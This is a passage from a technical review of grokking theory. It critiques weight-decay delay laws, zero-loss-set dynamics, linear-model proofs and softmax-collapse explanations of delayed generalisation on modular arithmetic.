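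The factor of two also changes how to interpret that measured rate. Truong and colleagues compare it with ηλ = 0.001 and conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage by about 40%. If the rate is compared with 0.002 instead, AdamW slows the shrinkage by about 30%.

### The lower bound

Truong and colleagues call their law tight, meaning that they bound the delay from both sides. Their main theorem is that the norm takes at least ln(V_mem/V_post)/(ηλ) steps to reach V_post. They derive this from the loose bound above, which is that V after n steps is at most (1 − ηλ)ⁿ V_mem.

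But an upper bound on the norm limits only how late the norm can reach V_post, so it can't give a lower bound on the time. The table contains a counterexample. The theorem requires at least 2,565 steps for V to fall from 3,900 to 300, yet weight decay alone, which is the process in the proof, takes 1,282.

An appendix gives a better argument. With a zero gradient, no step can reduce V by more than a fraction 2ηλ, so V takes at least ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ) steps to fall from V_mem to V_post. The appendix states the theorem with 4ηλ in the denominator but proves it with 2ηλ. The argument establishes the Θ law for weights that shrink freely.

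Truong and colleagues extend the lower bound to a class of training methods, but they define the class by assuming that the weight norm can't fall faster than some fixed multiple of ηλ per step. Real training may break this limit, because the gradient can also reduce the norm once the weights are off the zero-loss set.

### The weights leave the zero-loss set

Weight decay moves the weights off the zero-loss set almost at once. In Musat's toy model, two weights fit perfectly if they add up to 2. One step of weight decay at the standard settings takes (5, −3) to (4.995, −2.997), which adds up to 1.998. The loss is no longer zero, so neither is the gradient, and gradient descent increases both weights.

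If weight decay is weak, the gradient keeps the sum close to 2 while the weights move along the line of perfect fits towards (1, 1). Their squared norm V starts at 34 and approaches 2 without reaching it. At the step where the formula predicts V = 2, the actual value is about 3.9, and the model's answer to 3 + 4 is about 6.0 instead of 7. The model needs about 50% more steps to get within 0.5 of the right answer.

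A transformer has the same problem on a larger scale. If its gradient stayed at zero, V would fall past 300 towards zero, and the network would lose everything it had learned. For the norm to level off under gradient descent, the gradient has to cancel the decay, so its length must grow to λ√V_post, or about 17. In the first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues report a gradient of only about 0.05 at memorisation. So the gradient may well be negligible when the norm starts to fall, but it can't be by the time the norm levels off.

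They also accept that AdamW breaks the small-gradient assumption, since its steps need not shrink with the gradient. They therefore replace the derived rate for AdamW with one measured from training runs. This may be a sensible way to make predictions, but the rate is no longer derived from the update rule.

In the delay-law paper, Truong and colleagues try to show that the network stays close to a perfect fit throughout. Their bound on the rise in training loss is proportional to ηλV_mem ln(V_mem/V_post), which they treat as negligible when η is small enough. At the standard settings this comes to 0.001 × 3,900 × 2.565, or about 10, before multiplying by a constant that they don't specify. Guessing uniformly among the 97 answers gives a loss of only 4.6, so the bound does not rule out a network that has forgotten its training examples.

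Liu and colleagues had already dealt with this stage in a simplified model. It has two variables: the norm, and the "messiness" of the representation, which runs from 0 for numbers in order along a line to 1 for random positions. After memorisation the norm shrinks freely until the training loss starts to rise. At that boundary the gradient cancels part of the decay, and the network drifts along the boundary towards a tidier representation. The total time is

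t = (L + h tan φ) / (ηγ).

Here L is the distance to cover in the logarithm of the norm, h is the distance to cover in messiness, and φ is the angle between the boundary and the direction of pure shrinkage. Without the h tan φ term, the formula reduces to the norm formula.

The extra term helps explain why grokking takes longer with less data. In the toy model, the angle was larger with 45 training examples than with 55, so the drift was slower. With 25 or 35 examples, the boundary didn't lead to the generalising solution. The delay law has no such term, so it can reflect the amount of data only through the two norms.

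Free shrinkage and drift both take time proportional to 1/γ. The 1/γ relation that Liu and colleagues found on modular addition is therefore good evidence that weight decay sets the timescale, but it can't show how much of the delay comes from each.

### From a smaller norm to a right answer

A more basic problem with the derivation is that shrinking the weights doesn't by itself change the network's answers. Weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor. If this scales all the network's scores together, the highest-scoring answer stays the same. Taken literally, the process in the derivation would leave such a network with the same memorised table, stored in smaller weights. The gradient has to change the direction of the weights, but the derivation sets it to zero.

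To fill this gap, Truong and colleagues assume in the delay-law paper that, among weights that fit the training data, the held-out loss grows at least in proportion to the squared distance from the Fourier solution. Any network with a squared norm clearly above V_post must then do worse on held-out examples.

This assumption can't be true in general. For instance, swapping two hidden units in the Fourier solution increases the distance but not the loss. Even if the assumption held, it would imply only that networks with large norms do badly, whereas the delay law requires that a network whose squared norm has fallen to V_post does well.

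In the first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues openly call the link an "empirical bridge". They measure the squared norm at which held-out accuracy jumps in one set of runs, call it V⋆, and use it to predict other runs. In their main configuration, V_mem was about 11,900 and V⋆ was about 2,500. The squared norm eventually settled at around 4% of V_mem, or roughly 480, so the networks had generalised long before the norm reached its final value.

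The corrected delay law overestimates how fast the norm shrinks under AdamW, which makes the predicted delay too short, and how far the norm has to shrink, which makes it too long. These errors partly cancel, which may be why the prediction is fairly close to the measured 1,000 steps.

In the same paper, Truong and colleagues add a condition on direction. They measure the angle α between the current weights and the weights at memorisation, and they argue that a positive delay requires both a fall in the norm and a turn through some critical angle α⋆, given by

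sin α⋆ = M / (G √V_mem),

leaving out small error terms. M is the change in scores needed to correct enough of the wrong held-out answers, and G measures how strongly the scores respond to the weights. With their estimates of 800 for M, 10 for G and 109 for √V_mem, α⋆ is about 47°, close to the angle they observed when networks grokked.

The proof treats the scores as linear functions of the weights from memorisation to grokking. A turn of 47° moves the weights by at least 80 from a starting point 109 from the origin, which is a long way for a linear approximation to hold in a transformer. Still, the theory is better than the delay law alone because it includes a change that could alter the answers. Including that change also means that the norm is no longer a sufficient explanation, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge.

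### The detection term

The full delay law has a second term, for the time needed to detect that the network has generalised. Truong and colleagues add up the amount by which the held-out loss exceeds that of the Fourier solution at each step, until the total reaches ln(p/δ), where δ is an acceptable probability of error. If the excess is at least Δ_min per step, this takes on the order of ln(p/δ)/Δ_min steps.

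This has no clear connection to grokking. An observer with noisy readings might need such a test, but experimenters read T_grok directly from the accuracy curve, without accumulating evidence. The total also grows only while the network is doing worse than the Fourier solution, whereas Truong and colleagues start counting when the network reaches that solution.

The term is probably tiny. The paper's regression of the loss gap on the energy outside the Fourier frequencies implies an excess of about 3 during the plateau. With p = 97 and δ = 1%, ln(p/δ) is about 9, so the term is around three steps, ignoring constants.

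### No norm separation, no delay?

Truong and colleagues also claim that under weight decay, a network can have a positive grokking delay only if there is norm separation, with V_mem greater than V_post. They argue by contradiction. If V_mem were no greater than V_post, weight decay could only lower the norm further, so the network would have no gap to cross and therefore no delay.

The argument again assumes that a network with a small norm has generalised. But the paper's own networks could memorise with a squared norm of about 600, so a small norm does not guarantee generalisation. The proof covers the case of a network that passes V_post without a visible transition, but shows only that no delay can occur "under the norm-separation mechanism". This is close to a tautology, because a delay could still have some other cause.

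One of their own results is hard to reconcile with the claim. At λ = 2, the average squared norm was 599 at memorisation and 602 at the end, so the formula predicts practically no delay. Yet three of the ten networks grokked, after an average of about 44,000 steps. The norm averages may include networks that never generalised, and the step count may include the time taken to memorise, so this isn't a clean counterexample. But a norm ratio of about 1 doesn't explain the result, which still needs an explanation.

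In the first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues limit the claim to training in which the norm is already shrinking. Sparse parity, their example of a task without norm separation, is not covered because the norm grows in that case. They treat it separately and leave a theorem covering both cases to future work.

### Three regimes of weight decay

The delay-law paper predicts three outcomes, depending on the strength of weight decay. If weight decay is too weak, the norm shrinks too slowly for the network to generalise before training ends. At intermediate strengths, the network memorises first and generalises later. If weight decay is too strong, it overwhelms the gradient from the start and the network never memorises.

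The formula can put a number on the lower boundary. With a budget of B steps after memorisation, the network generalises in time only if

λ > ln(V_mem/V_post) / (2ηB).

For a norm ratio of 13 and a budget of 15,000 steps, that means a weight decay above about 0.09. In the experiments by Truong and colleagues, no networks grokked within 15,000 steps at λ = 0.01, and all grokked at λ = 0.1.

Truong and colleagues give two different explanations for the failures at low weight decay. In their discussion, they say that the gap closes too slowly, which follows from the theory. Where they report the experiment, they say that there is no gap, because the norm at the end of training was close to the norm at memorisation. But those networks never generalised, so their final norm doesn't show what norm a generalising solution would have. At λ = 0.01 the formula gives a delay of about 128,000 steps,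 so the runs were probably too short.

The theory gives no comparable formula for the upper boundary, which depends on whether the gradient outweighs the decay early in training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) provides evidence from outside the Truong group. Verma trained four-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and found the lower boundary at a weight decay λ of about 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.020. Nearly all the networks grokked once λ reached 0.1. They still grokked quickly at λ = 2, where most of the one-layer networks of Truong and colleagues failed, but at λ = 10 they collapsed, with all their attention heads producing the same pattern.

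The three regimes therefore look real, though their boundaries vary with the network and the length of training. They are weak evidence for this formula, because any theory in which weight decay drives generalisation, including circuit efficiency, would predict that too little weight decay leaves the network memorising and too much stops it from learning.

### Shortcuts and structured solutions

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong extend the delay law beyond arithmetic. A network may rely on a shortcut, such as recognising a waterbird by the water behind it, before it learns the features that define the class. They propose that weight decay moves the network from a shortcut with a large norm to a structured solution with a smaller norm, and that grokking is a special case in which the shortcut is a memorised table.

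The theorem makes three structural assumptions. The zero-loss set must contain both shortcut and structured solutions. Every shortcut solution must have a squared norm of at least V_sc, and at least one structured solution must have a squared norm of at most V_st, where V_sc is greater than V_st. Training must reach a shortcut solution first. The theorem also requires a smooth loss, a zero gradient everywhere on the zero-loss set, and a learning rate η no greater than λ divided by the smoothness constant of the loss. Under these conditions, the delay is of order ln(V_sc/V_st)/(ηλ), with the same three regimes.

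The constant is further off here than in the delay-law paper. Truong and Truong write the decay term as 2λθ, so each step shrinks the weights by a fraction 2ηλ and the squared norm by about 4ηλ. For a norm ratio of 13 at the standard settings, that gives about 640 steps, a quarter of what the formula gives with a constant of 1.

The assumption about norms also fits poorly with a long delay. If every shortcut solution has a squared norm of at least V_sc, a network that starts at V_sc stops being a shortcut solution as soon as its norm falls. But the formula gives the time until the squared norm reaches V_st. Between those two values, the network is no longer a shortcut that fits perfectly, but it isn't necessarily a structured solution either, and the theorem doesn't cover its behaviour.

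Truong and Truong add a further condition, which they call clean norm separation, for predicting the length of the delay. Some measure of which solution the network is using must rise and fall with the norm and switch sharply between the two solutions. They introduce this condition to explain why the timing formula fails on images. But it amounts to requiring that the network's solution can be identified from its norm, which is much of what the theory was meant to show.

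The most serious problem is that Remark 2.5 reverses the order of the two norms in Definition 2.2, giving the shortcut the smaller norm and so putting it closer to the small initial weights. With that order, ln(V_sc/V_st) and the predicted delay are both negative. The same reversal appears later in a conjecture that shrinking norm gaps explain why some abilities of large language models appear suddenly as the models grow.

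The theorem needs the structured solution to have a smaller norm than the shortcut. The argument from small initial weights therefore works against the assumption that training finds the shortcut first, since a growing norm would reach the size of the structured solution before that of the shortcut. The remark offers two other reasons why training might find the shortcut first, neither of which depends on the norm. Gradient descent tends to learn simple features early, and shortcut solutions tend to occupy wide, flat regions of the loss landscape.

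## A second norm account: slow movement among solutions that already fit

The loss gradient keeps weight decay from shrinking the weights freely. In a second version of the norm account, the gradient cancels only the part of the shrinkage that would spoil the fit. The rest moves the network along the zero-loss set, from one perfect fit to another, towards a smaller norm. This changes the direction of the weight vector, so the network's answers to unseen examples can change too.

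### An example with two weights

In a simple example, a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Its only training example has input 1 and target 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². The perfect fits form the curve ab = 1, and the squared norm V = a² + b² is smallest on that curve at (1, 1), where it equals 2.

Suppose training has reached a = 4.47 and b = 0.22, where V is 20. If both weights shrank in proportion until V was 2.5, their product would drop to 0.125 and the network would no longer fit. The point on the curve with V = 2.5 is a = 1.41, b = 0.71. Reaching that point requires b to grow, even though weight decay pulls it down.

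The gradient makes it grow. Weight decay lowers the product ab at a rate of about 2λ, while the gradient raises it at a rate of 2V(1 − ab). The two balance when 1 − ab = λ/V. With λ = 0.01 and V = 20, the product is 0.9995, so a tiny error in the fit is enough to hold the network next to the curve. (Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so a time of 1/λ means 1/(ηλ) steps.)

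Only the part of weight decay that points along the curve still has an effect, and it gives

dV/dt = −2λ(V − 4/V).

Free shrinkage would give −2λV. Solving the equation, the time to go from V₀ to V₁ along the curve is

t = (1/2λ) ln( √(V₀² − 4) / √(V₁² − 4) ).

Starting from V₀ = 20, the two accounts predict these times, in units of 1/λ:

| V₁ | Free shrinkage | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
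| 5 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 2.5 | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| 2.1 | 1.13 | 1.72 |
| 2.01 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 1.15 | never |

Far above the minimum the accounts agree, since at V = 20 the norm falls at 99% of the free rate. At V = 2.5 it falls at only 36% of that rate. Close to the minimum, every tenfold reduction in the remaining distance takes a further 0.58/λ. (The formula is for very weak decay. At any actual λ, the weights settle at V = 2 − λ, with a slightly imperfect fit.)

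This complicates a delay law that uses the norm after grokking as its end point. If that norm is the minimum, the network only approaches it, so the predicted time depends on the chosen tolerance.

The example illustrates the timing but not the generalisation, because every point on the curve ab = 1 gives the same function, so the network's answers never change. In Musat's earlier example, where two weights have to add up to 2, moving along the line of perfect fits does change the answers.

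### The theorem of Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir

Boursier and colleagues prove that training behaves in this way for a wide class of losses, provided that weight decay is very weak. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ.

They assume that the loss is smooth and that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. Together with a mild technical condition on the loss, this ensures that training without weight decay converges to a single point. They also assume that the connected set of stationary points containing that point is a smooth surface, and that the loss rises at least quadratically in every direction leading off the surface.

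Training then has two phases. Over any fixed length of time, the path with weight decay approaches the path without it as λ goes to zero, so the network fits its examples as if there were no decay. Over times of order 1/λ, the path approaches a flow that moves along the surface in whichever direction reduces the norm fastest. This slow phase starts from the point where training without weight decay would end. The switch between phases happens at a time of order ln(1/λ), which is far earlier than 1/λ when λ is small.

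The main idea of the proof is to track Φ(θ), the point where training without weight decay would end if it started from weights θ. A step along the loss gradient doesn't change Φ(θ), because it only moves the network along the same path to the same end point. So only weight decay can move Φ(θ), and it does so slowly. Since the surface attracts nearby paths, the network stays close to Φ(θ).

The theorem gives a reason for the long delay in grokking, but not for the generalisation that follows. It makes no assumptions about unseen examples, and Boursier and colleagues say that it does not by itself imply any improvement in test loss. It also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the smallest norm. As λ goes to zero, the final weights approach points where no small movement along the surface lowers the norm to first order, and there may be many such points. Gu and colleagues' proof that low-norm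 solutions of modular addition generalise concerns the smallest norm overall, so the two results together don't prove that networks grok.

One experiment by Boursier and colleagues resembles filling in the blanks of an addition table. They generated a 20 × 20 table of rank 3, meaning that three patterns of rows and columns account for all of it, and trained a model on half of the entries. The model, a product of two 20 × 10 matrices, could represent tables of rank up to 10. With λ = 0.001, it fitted the given entries almost at once, using ten patterns. Seven of the patterns began to fade at about time 100, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the missing entries.

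The theorem may not cover the end of this run. The solutions that generalise in this example are low-rank, and low-rank solutions can lie at singular points, where the set of perfect fits stops being a smooth surface. Boursier and colleagues leave convergence to such points as an open problem.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) had already described early and late phases of training that lead to different kinds of solution, in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant c multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of c, with very large initial weights and very weak weight decay. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a model with fixed internal features. Much later, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum norm. Their analysis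 covers both regression and classification, whereas the later theorem excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly. But it applies only in the limit of infinitely large initial weights, and it doesn't describe the slow movement between the two phases.

### Staying near the zero-loss set

Musat studied the same question at about the same time, for networks trained with squared error. Under gradient flow, the sum of the training loss and the penalty λV never increases. A network that starts on the zero-loss set with squared norm V₀ therefore never has a training loss above λV₀, and with weak decay it stays near the set. Musat also shows that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the zero-loss set as the network approaches it, so the gradient can keep the network near the set but can hardly move it along the set.

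These two bounds don't quite complete the argument, because a loss of λV₀ allows a distance of order √λ from the set. At that distance, the gradient's small component along the set could be of order λ, which is as strong as weight decay. In the two-weight example, the balance of forces keeps the distance at order λ, which makes this component negligible. The argument through Φ(θ) avoids the problem.

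Musat assumes that the network has at least as many weights as conditions to satisfy, but the standard transformer has fewer. A further theorem shows that the zero-loss set has no singular points for almost every choice of target outputs. Modular addition is one particular choice, so it could be an exception.

Musat trained small two-layer networks on modular addition and compared each update with the direction along the zero-loss set that lowers the norm fastest. The two agreed best while the networks were grokking, so they must have agreed less well during the plateau. This is a weakness because the account is meant to explain how long the plateau lasts.

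A simulation makes a stronger case. Musat let only the first layer of a two-layer network evolve, and at every step set the second layer to the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly. The first layer then followed the gradient of

‖W₁‖² + (smallest ‖W₂‖² that fits the data, given W₁),

which is the squared norm V of the whole network. The training loss was exactly zero throughout, so fitting the data better could not have caused any of the changes.

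A network with 512 hidden units learned addition modulo 37 from 70% of the 703 unordered pairs. In five runs, held-out accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The first layer also changed from random numbers into the kind of circles the Fourier solution uses.

So movement along the zero-loss set towards smaller norm is enough to produce both a delay and Fourier features. In this simulation λ only multiplies the overall speed, so the delay must be proportional to 1/λ. The simulation can't establish that ordinary training follows the same path, because there the second layer takes time to adjust and the network first has to find a perfect fit.

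### Weights that the training data cannot see

In a model that is linear in its weights, the slow phase can be worked out exactly. Suppose the model has m weights and n training examples, with m larger than n. The weight vector splits into a visible part, which determines the outputs on the training examples, and an invisible part, which has no effect on those outputs but can still affect the outputs on other examples.

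The training loss has no gradient in the invisible directions at any point in training. Under gradient descent, the invisible part is therefore multiplied by exactly 1 − ηλ at each step, while the visible part settles quickly and then stops changing. The zero-loss set is flat, and if V_min is the smallest squared norm on it, the excess V − V_min shrinks freely. In such a model, the only error in the free-shrinkage account is that it applies the rate that is correct for the invisible weights to all the weights.

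Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, turned this into a complete proof of grokking for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared norm. They prove that the model fits its training examples early, that its error on new examples stays high long afterwards, and that this error eventually becomes small. Neither Boursier and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues prove all three.

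For normally distributed inputs, the number of steps before the error on new examples falls to ε is at least

ln( (m − n)ν² / (8mε) ) / (2.02 ηλ),

where ν² is the variance of the initial weights. One of their standard settings has 100 examples, 1,000 weights, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. The formula then gives at least 12,000 steps. Their bound for the training error, with the usual estimate from random matrix theory for one of its terms, gives at most about 1,500. Halving λ doubles the 12,000 but leaves the 1,500 unchanged. In their simulations, both times depended on the settings in much the way the bounds predict.

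This formula has the same form as the corrected delay law, a logarithm divided by about 2ηλ. But its logarithm compares the size of the invisible weights with the acceptable error, rather than the norm of a memorising solution with that of a generalising one.

The flat case also gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of account matters for transformers. In the first-passage experiments of Truong and colleagues, V fell from about 11,900 to about 2,500 before the networks generalised. If the zero-loss set were flat and the minimum V on it were the networks' final value of about 480, this fall would take only 11% longer than under free shrinkage.

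### The weight-decay clock

Momentum changes the rate. A common form of gradient descent keeps a running velocity, multiplies it by β at each step, and adds the new gradient step to it. With β = 0.9, a steady force eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step as it would without momentum. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves this case exactly for linear models with squared error. If the penalty on the weights is part of the loss, its pull passes through the velocity, and the invisible weights take about

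((1 − β)/(ηλ)) ln(initial size / final size)

steps to shrink. If weight decay acts on the weights separately, as it does in AdamW, momentum doesn't amplify it and the factor (1 − β) disappears. With β = 0.95, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.002, the invisible weights shrank by 0.21% per step with the penalty in the loss and by 0.01% per step with separate decay, as the formulas predict.

Kim also divides the invisible weights into those that affect some unseen example and those that affect no example at all. Both kinds shrink at the same rate, but only the first kind can change the test loss. Shrinking these weights helps only if the solution with the smallest norm generalises well. Depending on the data, the test loss can fall below its final value and then rise towards it as they shrink.

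The test on modular addition used a two-layer network with modulus 17, trained on 158 of the 289 pairs. Its initial weights were five times the usual size, which favours memorising. The network fitted its training pairs after about 400 steps and reached 90% held-out accuracy after about 10,500. Kim then trained it with 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90% in time, the number of steps was almost proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with an exponent of 1.01. All the runs used the same initial weights and training pairs, so they don't show how much the result varies with either.

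The proportionality is good evidence for the clock, but the length of the delay suggests that something else contributes to it. At the rate Kim calculates, an invisible weight would shrink to about 0.2% of its size between steps 400 and 10,500. It is hard to see why the network would need to shrink these weights so far before it could generalise. Most of the delay may be the time the network took to change its features, which a linear model can't do.

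Kim found direct signs of this slow movement. At step 2,000, Kim identified the directions in weight space that did not affect the fit to the training data, then tracked the weights along them. The weights' components in these directions shrank several times more slowly than predicted, because the directions themselves rotated as the network learned. The test loss approached its final value at 0.045% per step, compared with a predicted 0.060%.

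### Features that grow on the same clock

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) try to explain the feature learning itself. Weight decay leaves a small error in the fit, like the gap between 0.9995 and 1 in the two-weight example, and they argue that this error drives the network to build new features.

Their main quantity, Λ, measures how strongly small changes to the weights can change the outputs in a given pattern, such as a wave of one frequency. It comes from the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for describing how a network's outputs respond to training. In a two-layer homogeneous network with fixed features, the fraction of a pattern that remains unlearned is

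2λ / (Λ + 2λ).

With λ = 0.01, a pattern with Λ = 2 falls short by 1%, while one with Λ = 0.02 falls short by 50%. The patterns the network represents poorly therefore have the largest relative errors, even when every training answer is correct.

If the features can change, these errors feed back into Λ. For a single Fourier wave, and after several approximations, Pracher and colleagues obtain

dΛ/dt = 2λ( ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ ),

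where y is the size of the wave in the target and a measures how strongly the error strengthens the feature. They assume that a is positive, which the theory does not guarantee.

When λ is much smaller than Λ, this is the equation for V in the two-weight example, with ay = 4. V started above its balance point in that example and fell, but a wave that the network has barely learned starts below its balance point, so Λ grows. The growth is slow because the error driving it is proportional to λ, so the delay is again proportional to 1/(ηλ). In this theory, the delay is the time a useful feature takes to grow, although weight decay still determines how fast it grows.

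The theory also gives an upper limit on weight decay, for which the delay law has no formula. Stronger decay lowers the balance point of Λ. If the network needs a strength Λ_g to generalise, it can never get there once λ reaches

(ay − Λ_g²) / (2Λ_g),

however long training lasts. A separate limit marks where the network can no longer fit its training examples.

Pracher and colleagues tested these predictions on 7,560 two-layer networks, all trained on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps with different learning rates and weight decays. Among the networks that eventually reached 90% held-out accuracy, the time to reach 10% was proportional to 1/(ηλ). In a grid of 1,890 one-block transformers, the time to reach 80% followed the same rule. The boundaries between memorising, grokking and failing had roughly the predicted shapes, but the researchers fitted the constants in the predicted curves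 to those same boundaries, so the match doesn't test how much Λ grew.

A separate two-layer network trained on addition modulo 97 gave more direct evidence of feature growth. Periodic structure in its tangent kernel strengthened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was already flat for much of that time.

Pracher and colleagues point out that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) can't distinguish feature learning from models with fixed features, because ridge regression shows the same delay. Both norm accounts also predict this scaling, so finding it in an experiment doesn't favour any of these theories.

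### What the theorems cover

None of these mathematical results applies to a transformer trained with AdamW:

| Work | What the mathematics covers | Tests on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Boursier and colleagues | Gradient flow with very weak decay, on smooth losses with bounded weights | None |
| Musat | Gradient flow with very weak decay, for squared error | Small two-layer networks, and a simulation at p = 37 |
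| Xu and colleagues | Gradient descent on linear models | None |
| Kim | Gradient descent with momentum on linear models, and a local approximation for other networks | Two-layer network at p = 17 |
| Pracher and colleagues | Gradient flow on homogeneous networks, with further approximations for feature growth | Two-layer networks at p = 23 and 97, and transformers at p = 23 |

The argument for movement along the zero-loss set depends on the loss gradient being perpendicular to that set. AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which changes the direction of the step as well as the speed of movement, so the step can have a large component along the set.

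The two-weight example shows the effect. At a = 4.47 and b = 0.22, the gradient acts almost entirely on b, since a small change in b alters the product much more than the same change in a. AdamW's rescaling evens this out and raises both weights by about the same amount. Raising a increases the norm, which works against weight decay. If the equal steps are just large enough to keep ab at 1, the squared norm obeys

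dV/dt = −2λ(V − 2)

instead of −2λ(V − 4/V). Going from V = 20 to V = 2.5 then takes 1.79/λ, compared with 1.29/λ under gradient flow and 1.04/λ under free shrinkage. The direction of the effect agrees with the rate measured in transformers under AdamW, which is slower than free shrinkage, but two weights can't say how large it should be in a network with 220,000.

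## The view that the weight norm is not what matters

Both versions of the norm account link the grokking delay to weights that shrink after memorisation. Critics raise three objections. The first is that a network can grok without its norm falling, which a single network that groks while its norm rises would prove. The second is that a small norm is not sufficient for grokking, which two networks with equally small norms but different results would show. The third is that something else causes both grokking and the fall in the norm, so changing the norm alone would not change the delay.

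If a network groks without weight decay, then weight decay isn't necessary for grokking, but the norm may still matter when weight decay is on. In the same way, a headache can pass without aspirin, but aspirin may still have cured a particular headache.

### Grokking with a rising norm

Nanda and colleagues concluded from their transformer experiments that weight decay is necessary for grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample on modular addition in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 90% of the 529 pairs modulo 23, using squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The test loss still fell long after the training loss, although the delay law predicts an infinite delay when λ = 0. The weight norm also rose during training.

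Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network's features change. A network is lazy when its weights θ move so little from their starting values θ₀ that its output stays close to a linear approximation:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradients ∇f(θ₀, x) then act as fixed features, set by the random starting weights, and training only learns how to combine them. In the rich regime, the features themselves change. On this account, a network groks when it first fits its training examples with its initial features, which suit the task poorly, and later learns better ones. Grokking also requires enough data for the network to generalise eventually, but not so much that the test loss follows the training loss.

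The researchers tested the role of the initial features by keeping the inputs the same and changing the answers. They ranked possible sets of answers by how easily the initial features could fit them. With the easiest set, training and test loss fell together. With the set ranked 70th, test loss fell late, and with the set ranked 100th, it never fell.

This counterexample uses squared error and a shallow network. Under cross-entropy, networks with little training data usually don't generalise at all without weight decay, which seems to favour the norm account. But in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced these failures to numerical instability.

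### Rounding errors

Cross-entropy uses the softmax, which turns the score z_c of answer c into a probability by dividing e^(z_c) by the sum of e^(z_k) over all answers k. Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, and at that precision adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the right score leads every wrong one by about 16 (about 36 with 64-bit numbers), the wrong answers no longer change the sum. The loss on that example becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient through the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

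The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. Some began to generalise but stopped when collapse set in, which happened earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. With less training data, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. They also took a network that would otherwise have generalised and removed the gradient through the right answers from epoch 6,000 onwards. It stopped improving, so losing that part of the gradient is enough to halt generalisation.

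Their remedy, StableMax, replaces eˣ in the softmax with a function that changes more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

Suppose there are two possible answers, with scores of 16 and 0. The softmax gives the wrong one a probability of about one in nine million, while StableMax gives it 1/18, so the loss keeps a usable gradient. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs had stayed at chance with the softmax. With StableMax they grokked without weight decay, and their norm rose substantially as they did. Their output weights also concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the Fourier solution.

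This is the strongest evidence that grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm. It comes from modular addition with cross-entropy loss and an ordinary-sized training set, and it explains why earlier experiments needed weight decay.

### Growth that changes no answers

Softmax collapse happens only when scores are very large, and Prieto and colleagues also explain why they grow so large. Once a network gets all its training answers right, it can often keep lowering the cross-entropy by enlarging all its weights in proportion, which scales up every score and changes no answers. The researchers call this naive loss minimisation. After memorisation, the cosine of the angle between the weight updates and the direction that scales up the weights reached 0.9 in the output layers, at which point 81% of an update's squared length goes into scaling.

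Their second remedy, an optimiser called ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad"), removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights:

g⊥ = g − (θ · g / θ · θ) θ.

For weights (3, 4) and gradient (−3, −3), the part of the gradient parallel to the weights is (−2.52, −3.36), and subtracting it leaves (−0.48, 0.36). A step using the full gradient would mostly lengthen the weight vector, while a step using only the remainder mostly turns it.

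With this change to plain gradient descent, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Each step is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem it can only increase the norm. The delay disappeared even though the norm could not fall. On addition, a network trained with ⊥Grad also generalised sooner than one trained with the best weight decay the researchers found.

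Prieto and colleagues therefore explain the role of weight decay differently. It counteracts the useless growth and keeps the scores small enough to avoid collapse. At first, scaling up the weights still reduces the training loss by more than it increases the penalty on large weights, and held-out accuracy does not yet rise. Once this is no longer true, only updates that change the direction of the weights can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty.

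The norm still matters in this explanation because its growth wastes training time, but the network doesn't need a long return to a small norm.

Memorisation also has to be easy for the delay to appear. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual input, which has a separate slot for each number, with a random 14-digit binary code for each number. This made the examples harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay.

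### Other penalties and other data

Weight decay penalises the Euclidean norm, but other penalties also produce grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a small network on 40% of the pairs modulo 97. They replaced weight decay with a penalty on either the L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, or the nuclear norm, which favours matrices built from a few simple patterns. The network generalised late with both penalties, and the delay grew when the penalty was weakened or the learning rate was lowered. With the L1 penalty, the Euclidean norm increased while the network generalised.

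They also prove a general theorem. For learning rate α and penalty strength β, a network first fits its data and then takes on the order of 1/(αβ) steps to bring the penalised quantity close to its minimum. If low values of that quantity go with correct answers on new examples, the result is grokking.

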